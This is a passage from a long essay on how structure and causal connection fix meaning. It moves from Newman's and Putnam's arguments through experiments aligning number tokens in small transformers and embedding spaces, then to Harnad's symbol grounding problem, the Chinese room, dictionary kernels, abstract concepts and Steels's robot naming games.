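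Our interests determine which new cases we try, so someone might object that this account makes representation depend on what we want to predict. But whether a mapping succeeds in those cases is a fact about the network. We cannot make the mapping for familiar names work on unfamiliar ones by choosing to.

Errors raise a problem similar to Kripke's quus. Geiger, Harding and Icard require a representation to carry information that the system uses and to be capable of being wrong. Suppose a network follows the shapes algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. It misrepresents that pair if we judge it by the shapes algorithm, but another algorithm, with the exception built in, describes the network perfectly and counts the response as correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we may prefer the first algorithm because it is simpler and likely to predict more, or because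 a larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it.

The simpler description can explain Llama's mistakes about months. The model often gives the wrong answer to questions such as "What is twenty months after October?" When Feucht and colleagues copied its state from such questions into an addition problem, it produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but made its mistake when converting the sum into a month. A list of its right and wrong answers would fit its behaviour perfectly but wouldn't show where the mistake occurred.

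## One network, two vocabularies for the same numbers

Even if a network gets every sum modulo 113 right, its answers are consistent with 112 different choices of which token stands for 1. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained each network on the same arithmetic in two vocabularies, with nothing in the data linking a number's token in one to its token in the other. Their experiment tests how far structure alone can determine which number a token stands for, while an argument from 1928 suggests that structure alone can determine almost nothing.

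### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitches, for example, we can infer that their causes form a series, but not what the causes are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman objected, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), that any collection of things can have any structure we like if it has the right number of members.

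Three objects are enough to show this. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the relation "less than" holds for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). The objects can be any three things, such as a cup, a spoon and the Moon.

1. Pair 1 with the cup, 2 with the spoon and 3 with the Moon.
2. Define a relation S that holds from the cup to the spoon, from the cup to the Moon and from the spoon to the Moon, and in no other case.
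3. One number is now less than another exactly when S holds between their partners, so the pairing is an isomorphism.

The proof relies only on there being three things. The other five pairings also work, each with its own relation, and the same construction works for larger structures. So if we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains. Shea's scattered parents, who matched a circle of children, were another example of this.

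Newman answered the objection that S is only a list of pairs, not a real relation, by pointing out that real relations are easy to find too. Suppose we have named four events a, α, β and γ, and want a relation that links a to each of the others and links nothing else. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation. Newman saw no way for Russell to call it trivial and his own relation important if all we know about relations is which things they link. He concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as events happening near each other, and so had to give up the claim that we know only structure.

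### Swapping what words refer to

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied a similar construction to language, in what philosophers call the *permutation argument*. We can rearrange the world's objects in any way, for example by swapping Paris with Jupiter and leaving everything else in place, and reinterpret every word to match. "Paris" then refers to Jupiter, and "is a city" applies to Jupiter and to all the usual cities except Paris. "Paris is a city" is still true, and every other sentence also keeps its truth value. So even a complete list of true sentences would not determine what the words in them refer to.

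The obvious reply is that "Paris" refers to Paris because people's use of the name goes back to the city and not to the planet. *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems* (Collins 2009) similarly adds causal history to isomorphism to settle what a state refers to, much as Bartels did. Putnam's answer to this reply, which David Pears described in a review for the London Review of Books, is that the name for any causal relation we cite is open to reinterpretation too. That answer seems too quick, because if causes connect "Paris" to Paris, they do so whether or not anyone has a word for causation.

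### Counting the matches

Newman chose the pairing first and then defined a relation to fit it. If both sides already have their relations, far fewer pairings preserve them. Two isomorphic structures X and Y have exactly as many isomorphisms between them as X has automorphisms, which are rearrangements of X that preserve its relations. Let f be one isomorphism from X to Y. If g is any isomorphism from X to Y, applying g and then the inverse of f gives an automorphism of X. Conversely, applying any automorphism of X and then f gives an isomorphism from X to Y. These two operations undo each other, so each isomorphism corresponds to exactly one automorphism.

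Newman drew maps of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between acquaintances. One map shows a ring of four people, in which Ann knows Ben, Ben knows Cara, Cara knows Dev, Dev knows Ann, and nobody knows the person opposite. There are 24 ways to write the four names beside the dots, and eight are correct, since we can start with any of the four people and go round in either direction. If no two people are the same age and we add arrows from older people to younger ones, only one way is correct. The structure settles which dot stands for which person only if it has no symmetry, and only for a reader who knows that the lines stand for acquaintance and the arrows for age.

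### Two languages for one arithmetic

Riemenschneider and Frank started from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had trained to add. They gave it two "languages", each with its own 113 number tokens, equals sign and token for each task. Questions in both languages passed through the same attention and neuron layers. The training data contained the same 30 per cent of possible number pairs in both languages, and no question mixed languages.

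The researchers trained networks under five conditions: addition, two separately marked copies of addition, subtraction, addition with subtraction, and addition with the *maximum* (the larger of the two numbers). For each condition, they analysed 20 networks that had reached at least 98 per cent accuracy on unseen questions in every task and both languages.

They also worked out how much freedom each task leaves. The network stores a number's input token and its answer token separately, so we can relabel the two differently. Let σ relabel the inputs and τ the answers, with all arithmetic modulo 113. Every sum stays correct if

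τ(a + b) = σ(a) + σ(b)

for all a and b. The possible relabellings follow in three steps.

1. Write d for σ(0). Setting b to 0 gives τ(a) = σ(a) + d, and therefore σ(a + b) + d = σ(a) + σ(b).
2. Write g(x) for σ(x) − d. The last equation becomes g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b).
3. So g(2) is twice g(1), g(3) is three times g(1), and in general g(x) = kx, where k is g(1).

This gives

σ(x) = kx + d and τ(x) = kx + 2d

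With k = 1 and d = 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 8 + 9 = 17. There are 112 choices for k, which cannot be 0 because different numbers need different labels, and 113 choices for d. Addition therefore allows 112 × 113 = 12,656 relabellings. No answer keeps the same label under all of them, since even 0 becomes 2d.

With subtraction, the two copies of d cancel, because (ka + d) − (kb + d) = k(a − b). There are still 12,656 relabellings, but the answers now follow τ(x) = kx, which leaves 0 in place, as it must, because any number minus itself is 0. If a network both adds and subtracts, τ(x) must equal both kx + 2d and kx, so d is 0 and 112 relabellings remain.

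The maximum rules out the remaining relabellings. The larger of a and a is a, so inputs and answers must be relabelled in the same way. The relabelling must also preserve the order of the numbers from 0 to 112, so it must leave every number unchanged.

### What the networks learned

To compare the languages, Riemenschneider and Frank averaged a network's internal states for each answer in each language. They then measured the *cosine similarity* between the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Across all 113 answers, the similarity averaged 0.015 for networks trained only on addition and 0.843 for those that also learned to take the maximum.

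The researchers also tested *transfer* by training a simple classifier to recognise answers of 0 in one language, then trying it on the other. They did the same for answers of 1. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Training | Relabellings | Answers fixed | Similarity, answer 0 | Similarity, other answers | Transfer, answer 0 | Transfer, answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | none | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
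| Addition twice | 12,656 | none | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49% | 55% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and maximum | 1 | all | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

The results closely match what the algebra predicts. Subtraction aligned zero and almost nothing else, and the second copy of addition made little difference, so the alignment did not come from extra training. The transfer scores in the table come from tests that trained the whole network along with the classifier. The pattern was the same when the researchers froze the network and trained only the classifier.

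The network used the same parts of its state for both languages, even though it put the same numbers in different positions in each. After the network was trained on addition alone, the eight main directions along which the answers varied were nearly the same in both languages. Removing one language's directions lowered accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points, while removing directions taken from a separately trained network lowered it by 0.1.

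In a further test, the researchers made each number's input token and answer token in a language share parameters. This forces σ and τ to be the same, so kx + d = kx + 2d, which means d is 0 and addition alone fixes zero. They then asked questions whose answer was 0 in one language and read the answer using the other language's tokens. Across 20 networks and both directions, the most common reading was the correct zero in 35 of 40 cases, compared with 1 of 40 in the ordinary networks. Because the training questions had not changed, this is the best evidence that the symmetry itself matters.

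The algebra doesn't explain why the languages should align, since a network could keep them entirely separate and still answer every question. A plausible explanation is that the network saves parameters by using one circuit for both, so the numbers can be misaligned only in ways that still let the circuit work. Riemenschneider and Frank avoid claiming that a trained network's two languages must differ by one of the permitted relabellings.

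The alignment also fell far short of a translation. When the researchers read answers using the other language's tokens, networks trained on addition and the maximum were right only 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for guessing. It took 72 training runs to get 20 such networks that qualified, and most of the rejected ones had only just missed the threshold.

The maximum task also provides a simpler cue than order, which is how often each number is the answer. Among all possible pairs, 112 is the maximum in 225 and 0 in only one, and each number in between has a different frequency. The networks may have aligned the numbers partly by these frequencies. Frequency could not explain the alignment of zero under subtraction, where every answer is equally common.

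### Matching words with pictures

The relations among natural concepts are much messier than those among numbers, which can make the concepts easier to match. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, built one system of concepts from a huge collection of text and another from about nine million labelled photographs. A concept's position in each system depended on which other concepts it tended to occur with. The systems shared 434 concepts, and only one of the 434! possible one-to-one matches pairs every word with its own picture concept.

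They scored a match by whether concepts that were similar in one system were also similar in the other. Across thousands of matches, the more accurate ones scored higher, with a correlation of 0.99. With only ten concepts, the correlation was 0.16, and wrong matches often scored higher than the correct one. A concept in a larger system has more neighbours, so its position is more distinctive. If every concept were equally similar to every other, all matches would score the same.

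The scores also depended on the kind of mistake. Confusing two concepts of the same kind, such as a pear and an apple, lowered the score about an eighth as much as confusing a pear with a violin. But Roads and Love knew the right match from the start. They showed that the information needed to find it was present, but did not search for it themselves.

### Translating without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, carried out such a search on *text embeddings*, vectors that each stand for a whole passage. Different embedding models produce very different vectors for the same passage. The researchers took one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages, and trained a translator between them. They trained it so that its translations would resemble the other model's real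 vectors, give the original vectors when translated back, and preserve the similarities between passages.

To test it, they translated a passage's vector and looked for the closest of 8,192 vectors from the other model. Across pairs of models built on different base networks, the closest vector belonged to the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Without translation, accuracy was 0 per cent. The translators were trained on web searches and Wikipedia, and on medical records their accuracy fell to 1 per cent for some pairs. Between text models and CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.

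Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, reached 96 to 100 per cent on the same pairs of text models with a simpler method, which takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The method sorts each model's vectors into 20 or 30 clusters, then pairs the clusters across models so that the similarities among one model's clusters match those among the other's as closely as possible. The paired clusters serve as landmarks. If a passage in one model is close to certain landmarks, its likely counterparts in the other model are close to the corresponding ones. From these rough pairs, the method works out a rotation (or reflection) that carries one set of vectors onto the other, and then refines it. The success of such a simple transformation suggests that the two spaces have almost the same shape.

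However, both models had learned from human writing, and the passages for both came from the same source, so they were likely to contain similar clusters. The researchers also chose similarity between vectors as the relation to preserve. Whether such a match could give a language model's words their meaning is a separate question.

### Which relations count

These experiments show that structure can fix a match between two given systems, but they do not answer Newman's objection. In the networks that learned addition and the maximum, only one relabelling preserves both tasks. But an outsider who found such a network and did not know its tasks could read every number x as 112 − x. The maximum then becomes the minimum, and the sum of x and y becomes x + y + 1, just as it did when we swapped high and low in the eight-bit adder. Under this reading, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 109 + 108 + 1 = 105, which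 is also correct modulo 113. Every other relabelling also gives a pair of operations, though usually a stranger one. The match is unique only after someone or something has settled which operations the tasks are.

In *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, Isaac (2019) replies to Newman and Putnam that a claim of isomorphism makes sense only if both sides have relations before anyone maps them. For example, the fractions in order of size do not match the whole numbers in order of size, because there is always another fraction between any two. We could invent a different order for the fractions that does match, but this would not show that their order by size matches. For representation, Isaac also requires a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it.

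Isaac's example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on cats in the late 1950s. They knew that the wiring from the eye to the brain's visual cortex preserved some structure of the scene, but they didn't know which structure. Spots of light had no effect on the cells they recorded. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, an edge swept across the cat's view, and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel had discovered that the cells respond to moving edges, and they could not have made the cells respond to spots by defining a new relation.

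The philosopher David Lewis had a more general reply, based on a distinction between arbitrary and *natural* classes of things (van Fraassen 1997, *Putnam's Paradox*). The class of cats is natural because of what cats are like, while a class made up of Jupiter and every city except Paris is arbitrary. Lewis held that the right interpretation of a language must make good sense of what its speakers say and, as far as possible, assign natural classes and relations to their words. This rules out the strange reading of "is a city". Putnam cannot avoid this constraint by reinterpreting the word "natural", because the constraint comes from how the world is divided, not from what we say about it.

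The drawback is that we have to accept such a division as a fact about the world. Newman thought it absurd to count a relation's importance among the world's basic features. Lewis's view seems more reasonable for physical relations, since distance appears in the laws of physics and "has a name from a different alphabet" does not. It helps less with numbers. Adding x and y is perhaps more natural than adding them and then adding 1, but it is hard to see why taking the maximum would be more natural than taking the minimum.

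Natural relations also cannot settle which token stands for which number when the arithmetic has a symmetry. Doubling every number modulo 113 keeps every correct sum correct, so both readings of the tokens use ordinary addition and are equally natural. To tell the token for 1 from the token for 2, we need either another relation, such as order, or a connection to something outside the arithmetic.

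## A dictionary in a language you do not know

Someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would look up a word, find more characters, look those up, and never reach anything except characters. Stevan Harnad (1990) used this example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* to ask how symbols can mean anything to the system that uses them, and not just to an outside reader. As in the two-language networks, all the relations among the symbols are present, but nothing connects any symbol to the world.

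If Chinese is the learner's second language, the task is hard but perhaps not hopeless. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts, and Harnad points out that they already spoke a language, knew about the world, and could guess what ancient people were likely to write about. Roads and Love had a similar advantage when they compared words with photographs, because they could match the words with a second system of concepts.

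Someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary has nothing to match the characters with. Harnad thinks this task is impossible, and that a program that only manipulates symbols faces the same task. He adds that access to all of Chinese literature would not help, a claim that bears directly on language models.

### The Chinese room

Harnad regarded his dictionary as another form of a problem that Searle had raised ten years earlier in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle discussed programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burnt, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story did not say so. Some researchers said that the program literally understood the story.

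Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which are in fact background knowledge about restaurants, a story and some questions. Rules in English tell him which characters to hand back, and they identify the characters only by shape. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not know that they are about hamburgers, or even that they are answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly as follows:

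1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run it without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough.

According to the *systems reply*, Searle does not understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a larger system that does. The system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the characters and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still would not know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

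The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that something in Searle's head might understand Chinese even if Searle does not. Parts of our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had for breakfast, the answers would not describe Searle, so if anyone understands the conversation, it is someone other than Searle.

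Copeland seems right that Searle's failure to understand Chinese does not settle whether something else in his head understands it. This blocks Searle's inference but gives no reason to think that the memorised program understands Chinese, and Searle complains that supporters of the systems reply simply assume that it does. Other critics concede that the room understands nothing but think that a robot with cameras and limbs could understand.

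Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. Harnad agrees, defends Searle against the systems reply, and asks what is missing. His question would remain even if the systems reply were correct, because someone who thinks the whole room understands the word for hamburger must still explain what connects that word to hamburgers rather than hats.

The two questions also differ in how much they depend on consciousness. Harnad (2008), in *There is Only One Mind/Body Problem*, argues that Searle's example works because we know what it feels like to understand one language and not another. Harnad hypothesizes that a program's symbols mean nothing to it because they are ungrounded, but he does not claim that grounding them would guarantee felt understanding.

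### Symbols with a consistent interpretation

Harnad takes his definition of a *symbol system* from the theory of computation. It has eight conditions:

1. The system contains physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are also tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, not on their meanings.
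5. The system works by combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are basic.
7. Others are strings of basic tokens.
8. The whole system, including its rules, has a consistent interpretation, for example as statements about objects.

A simple thermostat is not a symbol system. We can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that rule is not written anywhere in it. A computer program that contains the rule as an instruction could be a symbol system.

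The eighth condition requires only that a consistent interpretation exists. A book also has one, but its readers supply it. The rules depend only on the symbols' shapes, so the system would behave the same way under another interpretation or none, as the eight-bit adder did when high and low voltages swapped meanings. The interpretation belongs to the system only if something in the system connects its symbols to what they are about.

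One reply is that we only need to connect the symbols to the world "in the right way", perhaps by attaching a camera. Harnad thinks this makes the problem sound much too easy, because a camera supplies images and the difficult part is working out which parts of them show horses.

### From horses and stripes to zebras

Harnad proposes to build meaning from the bottom up, starting with two abilities. *Discriminating* means telling whether two things are the same and, if not, how different they are. *Identifying* means giving one response, such as a name, to everything of a certain kind. We can discriminate between two animals without knowing what they are.

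1. **Iconic representations** make discrimination possible. They are copies of the shapes that objects cast on the senses, such as the outline of a horse on the retina. The brain can compare two of them by laying one over the other and registering how far they differ.
2. **Categorical representations** make identification possible. Icons cannot do this on their own because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, so an icon of a horse may closely resemble an icon of a mule. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from everything the learner might confuse with them. Some such filters may be innate, but people learn most of them by trying to sort things and finding out when they are wrong. Harnad suggests that neural networks could do this learning.
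3. **Symbolic representations** begin with names for these categories. The names can then combine into descriptions of new categories.

Suppose that someone has learned to identify horses and stripes by sight. They can then learn a new word from a description:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who knows what horses and stripes look like could use the description "striped horse" to recognise a zebra the first time they saw one. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and further words can inherit theirs from "zebra". The Chinese dictionary entry for zebra gives the same definition, but it helps only a reader who can already pick out horses and stripes.

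This account combines shared structure with causal connection. An icon shares the shape of the sensory pattern that produced it, and Harnad thinks this resemblance is objective because we can measure how well the pattern could be recovered from the icon. A categorical representation is a kind of detector. Harnad denies that either means anything by itself. An icon no more means a horse than a camera image does, and reliably responding "horse" is not yet stating that something is a horse. To be part of such a statement, the name must be able to combine with other names according to rules.

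Critics have doubted that the necessary features exist. Wittgenstein argued that no feature is common to everything we call a game, and the same might be true of horses. Harnad replies that we do sort horses successfully, so our senses must receive something that makes this possible. The success of image-recognition networks has since supported his view for things like horses, though games are harder because we do not recognise them by shape.

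A more serious difficulty is explaining error. Suppose people first use the word "gold" for any shiny yellow metal and later discover fool's gold, a mineral that looks similar. They change the features they look for, but they don't conclude that fool's gold used to be gold. Harnad accepts this example from Kripke and says that the features are always provisional. But then something besides the features must make it true that people were trying to pick out gold all along. Harnad's later paper mentions feedback from the consequences of sorting things wrongly. That could provide a standard for error, as a wasted flight does for the honeybee's dance, but the standard would then depend mostly on the learner's needs or on other speakers.

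### How many words need grounding?

Harnad claims only that experience must ground some words directly. He and his colleagues therefore asked how few words it would have to ground for a reader to learn all the others from definitions. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008) used an invented dictionary to work out a method for answering this. Six of the dictionary's words form a smaller dictionary.

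| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| fruit | eatable thing |
| eatable | good |
| good | not bad |
| bad | not good |
| thing | thing |
| not | not |

We draw an arrow from each word to every word whose definition contains it, and then work backwards.

1. No definition contains "fruit", so we can remove it without making any other word harder to learn.
2. Only the definition of "fruit" contained "eatable", so we can now remove that too.
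3. "Good", "bad", "thing" and "not" remain, because each appears in some remaining definition. These four words are the *kernel*.
4. The kernel contains three circles. "Good" and "bad" define each other, while "thing" and "not" each define themselves. The reader must already know at least one word from each circle, for example "bad", "thing" and "not".

A reader who knows those three words can learn "good", then "eatable", then "fruit". The set would work just as well with "good" in place of "bad", so there are two smallest sets, each with three words.

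The same reasoning applies to any dictionary. If the reader knows no word in a circle, they can't learn any of them, because each word's definition contains another word from the circle. If they know at least one word in every circle, they can keep learning new words until they know them all. If they got stuck, every unknown word would have another unknown word in its definition, and following these through a finite dictionary would eventually lead round a circle of unknown words, which is impossible because they know a word in every circle.

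Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, applied the method to four English dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 1,396 |

The kernel is about a tenth of a dictionary, and a smallest set is between 1 and 2 per cent. Each dictionary has one kernel but a huge number of smallest sets. No known method finds these sets quickly in general, and their sizes for the two larger dictionaries are close approximations that took days to compute.

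This small set of words is enough only in a narrow sense. The researchers counted only the first meaning of each word, ignored word order, and left out words such as "if" and "not". They also treated a word as learned once the reader knew every word in its definition, although definitions rarely specify exactly what a word applies to. They claim that people must learn some words from experience first, and can then learn through experience and description together. They do not think people actually learn a few hundred words from experience and the rest from definitions.

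In 2008, the group suggested that the grounding words would probably be concrete words that people learn early. The first large study partly confirmed this. About three-quarters of the kernel forms a *core*, in which every word leads to every other through a chain of definitions. People learn core words earlier than most other words and use them more often, but core words are no more concrete than words outside the kernel. The remaining kernel words are more concrete.

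*Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi, 2025) analysed eight dictionaries after translating their definitions into a notation that better separates a word's different meanings. Simplifying the resulting graphs left words that people learn younger but that are also more abstract. This pattern was much less clear in ordinary dictionary graphs, and the translation lost many definitions.

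These results don't fit well with a simple picture in which all other words get their meaning from words like "horse" and "stripes". But they may reflect how people write dictionaries more than how people understand words. Harnad notes in *Language Writ Large* (2024), a discussion of language models, that lexicographers write for adults. An adult who looks up "good" already knows what it means, so an editor has little reason to avoid a circular definition.

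### Defining "justice" and "seven"

Nobody can point to justice as they can to a horse. The most direct way to ground abstract words is to define them with words that are already grounded. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues give the example of the German word *Schadenfreude*, which means glee at another's misfortune. A learner can pick up "glee" from examples of people who are and aren't gleeful, and "misfortune" probably from a definition. Harnad thinks that definitions can build on one another in this way up to "goodness, truth and beauty".

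Some evidence fits this view. People generally process concrete words more easily than abstract ones, perhaps because concrete words also bring images to mind while abstract words rely mostly on other words. *The impact of social interaction on abstract concepts* (Goriachun, Mirault and colleagues, 2026) reports that brain imaging often shows more activity in the left hemisphere for abstract words. This evidence suggests that language matters to abstract concepts, but not that a definition is enough to ground one. If we define justice as giving people what they deserve, we still have to ground "deserve", which is no easier to point to than justice.

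"Seven" is easier, because children can learn it by counting objects. Harnad's group allows for this, since they take categorising to mean doing the right thing with the right kind of thing. But defining seven as one more than six still depends on "one more", which we learn from what happens when we add an object, not from how anything looks. Counting objects doesn't help with −5, so its meaning must depend more on the relations among numbers.

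### Emotion, other people and metaphor

*Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes a hybrid view as the most widely accepted today. On this view, people ground concepts in their senses and movements, but also in inner states, emotions, language and social life. The view also holds that some of the brain's representations have no sensory format.

Emotion is a plausible source of meaning for words like "justice". Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues discuss experiments by Stavroula-Thaleia Kousta and others, in which people decided whether strings of letters were words. After controlling for other differences, the experimenters found that people recognised some abstract words faster than concrete ones because of the abstract words' emotional associations. But recognising a word quickly is not the same as knowing what it means. A child's anger at getting the smallest slice of cake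 may well help to ground "unfair". Yet people also get angry about bad luck and insults, so anger cannot be the whole meaning, and emotion helps even less with a word like "seven".

According to the *Words as Social Tools* theory, we rely more on other people for the meanings of abstract words because our surroundings do less to settle them. In one guessing task, participants asked for more hints about abstract concepts than about concrete ones. In *Processing abstract concepts through interaction*, Bîclea and Cosmoiu (2026) had people reply in writing to virtual partners who sent abstract messages such as "I avoided a conflict" or concrete ones such as "I photographed the lion". The abstract messages led to more questions, more expressions of uncertainty and more turn-taking. Participants were later better at recognising the faces of partners who had discussed abstract concepts, but no better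 at recognising their names.

Goriachun and colleagues tested the theory more directly with 60 French speakers, 20 working alone and 40 in pairs. They sorted 100 nouns twice, once by whether each word was social and once by whether it was abstract. Working in pairs helped people judge whether abstract social words, such as "culture", were social. But people in pairs made more mistakes than people working alone when judging whether those words were abstract. The researchers acknowledge that strong evidence for social grounding is still lacking.

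All these experiments tested adults who already knew the words, so they are better evidence of how people use abstract concepts than of how the concepts first got their content. Relying on others also cannot fully explain where that content comes from. If everyone learned "justice" only by asking someone else what it meant, the whole community would be in the position of the learner with Harnad's dictionary, where words are explained only by other words. But people also apply the word to actual verdicts and punishments and correct one another when they disagree, which a dictionary cannot do.

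Another proposal is that we understand abstract things through metaphors drawn from bodily experience. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson developed this idea, and *Understanding Spontaneous Symbolism in Psychotherapy Using Embodied Thought* gives "More Is Up" and "Affection Is Warmth" as examples. Such metaphors supposedly arise because the two things they link occur together. For instance, the water level in a glass rises as we pour more in. "More Is Up" preserves order, as a length scale does, because larger amounts correspond to greater heights.

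The main evidence is that everyday language is full of such metaphors. Supporters of grounded cognition also cite behavioural experiments. *Grounded cognition and the representation of momentum* describes one in which thinking about old age slowed people's responses, and another in which walking slowly made people judge someone else to be older. These results suggest that people associate age with slowness, but they don't show that the concept of age gets its meaning from slowness. Other laboratories have also had trouble reproducing several well-known effects of this kind.

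There is also evidence against the stronger claim that abstract concepts consist of bodily metaphors. *The experiential basis of concepts* reports that patients with damage to the motor cortex can still understand metaphors about movement. Words such as "justice" and "freedom" mostly activate brain areas involved in language and association, not those that control movement. An analysis of nearly 120 imaging studies concluded that abstract meanings depend more on language, emotion and social associations.

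Understanding a metaphor also requires knowing what it describes. People often picture justice as a pair of scales, but someone who knew only about scales could not work out that the weights stand for arguments rather than money. As with Bartels's street plan, the shared structure is useful once something else has determined what it applies to.

### The word "not"

None of these proposals deals easily with "not". Harnad mentions in a footnote that his system also needs a few logical words, including "not", "all" and "and" (the "&" in his definition of a zebra), but he does not explain how to ground them.

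His account of learning offers a starting point for explaining "not". A learner who can sort horses from everything else already treats some things as non-horses, so "not a horse" could name what the learner rejects. That would not yet explain "not" in sentences like "justice is not revenge", where there is nothing to sort by sight.

The role of "not" in reasoning may be enough to give it meaning, without any grounding in experience. The word turns true sentences false and false sentences true, and like the NOT gate, it would behave the same if we swapped the two values. The pattern of use therefore determines much more of what "not" means than of what "horse" means.

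## Robots that agree on names for what they see

Harnad proposed that names get their meaning from a learner's ability to sort things by sight, but a child picks up those names from people who already use them. In *The Talking Heads experiment*, the AI researcher Luc Steels (2015) describes an attempt to establish names without such people. In 1999, his team put pairs of movable cameras in front of whiteboards in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris, and stuck coloured shapes on the boards. Computer programs that began with no categories and no words took turns controlling the cameras. The experiment tested whether the programs could agree on names for what the cameras showed.

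### One round of the guessing game

Steels calls these programs *agents*. For each game, the system loads two of them into a pair of cameras and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer. Software divides each camera's image into shapes and measures every shape on several *channels*, which run from 0 to 1. Three channels are enough for an example with a triangle and a rectangle:

| | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Greyness |
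|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Rectangle | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.33 |

An agent forms categories by splitting a channel's range in half, and it can split either half again if it needs finer distinctions. Here a split at 0.5 on the vertical channel separates the shapes, but no split on the greyness channel could.

1. The speaker picks the triangle and looks for a category that fits it and nothing else in view. It finds "vertical position below 0.5", or "low".
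2. It has no word for this category, so it makes one up from random syllables, such as "lu".
3. The hearer has no entry for "lu", so the round fails. The speaker then points to the triangle by aiming its camera at it.
4. The hearer looks for a category of its own that singles out the triangle, and stores "lu" with that category.

When "lu" comes up again, the hearer can look for a shape that fits the word's category and point to it. The round succeeds if this is the shape the speaker picked.

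Each agent keeps a score for every pairing of a word with a category. After a success, both agents add 0.1 to the score of the pairing they used. The speaker also lowers the scores of its other words for that category, and the hearer lowers the scores of its other categories for that word. After a failure, both subtract 0.1 from the score of the pairing they used. Agents prefer pairings with high scores, so a word that works gets used more often and tends to replace other words for the same category.

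The triangle is on the left as well as low, so the hearer might store "lu" as "left". The two agents would still succeed whenever the low shape was also the one on the left, and if it always was, no round would expose the difference. When a scene has two shapes on the left and only one of them is low, the hearer can't tell which to point to. The round fails, and the hearer adds "low" as a second possible meaning of "lu".

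Two agents with the same category can still fail to communicate, because they see the board from different positions. The cameras stand about a metre apart, so a shape near the middle of the board may be on the left of one image and on the right of the other.

### Four months of games

In the first run, which lasted four months, just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games. For roughly the first half of these games, the success rate was mostly between 70 and 80 per cent. Pointing at random would succeed half the time with two shapes in view and a quarter of the time with four. The agents accumulated 8,000 words and 500 categories, but eight words for positions and colours accounted for about 80 per cent of word use.

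Members of the public could teach the agents words over the internet. Two of the eight common words were "down" and "rouge", and a third, "wogglesplat" (left), probably came from a visitor too, since the agents built their own words from simple syllables, like "gorewa" (top).

In the first few days, the agents did badly and their vocabulary broke down. The team then discovered that a programming error had stopped hearers from finding the shape that the speaker pointed to. After the team fixed it, the agents quickly built a working vocabulary. The fix accidentally tested whether pointing mattered, but its effect can't be isolated because the team fixed other errors at the same time and had just made the scenes in Paris much simpler.

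### Steels's claim of a solution

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, counts a symbol as grounded if the system has a method, such as a classifier, for deciding which objects the symbol applies to. Robots met that standard in the early 1970s, when one called Shakey could follow a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid. But Shakey's programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should apply to. Steels sees a similar shortcoming in robots that learn from labelled examples, because people choose the examples and supply the words. He therefore takes the real problem to be whether robots can create their own categories and words and coordinate them with one another.

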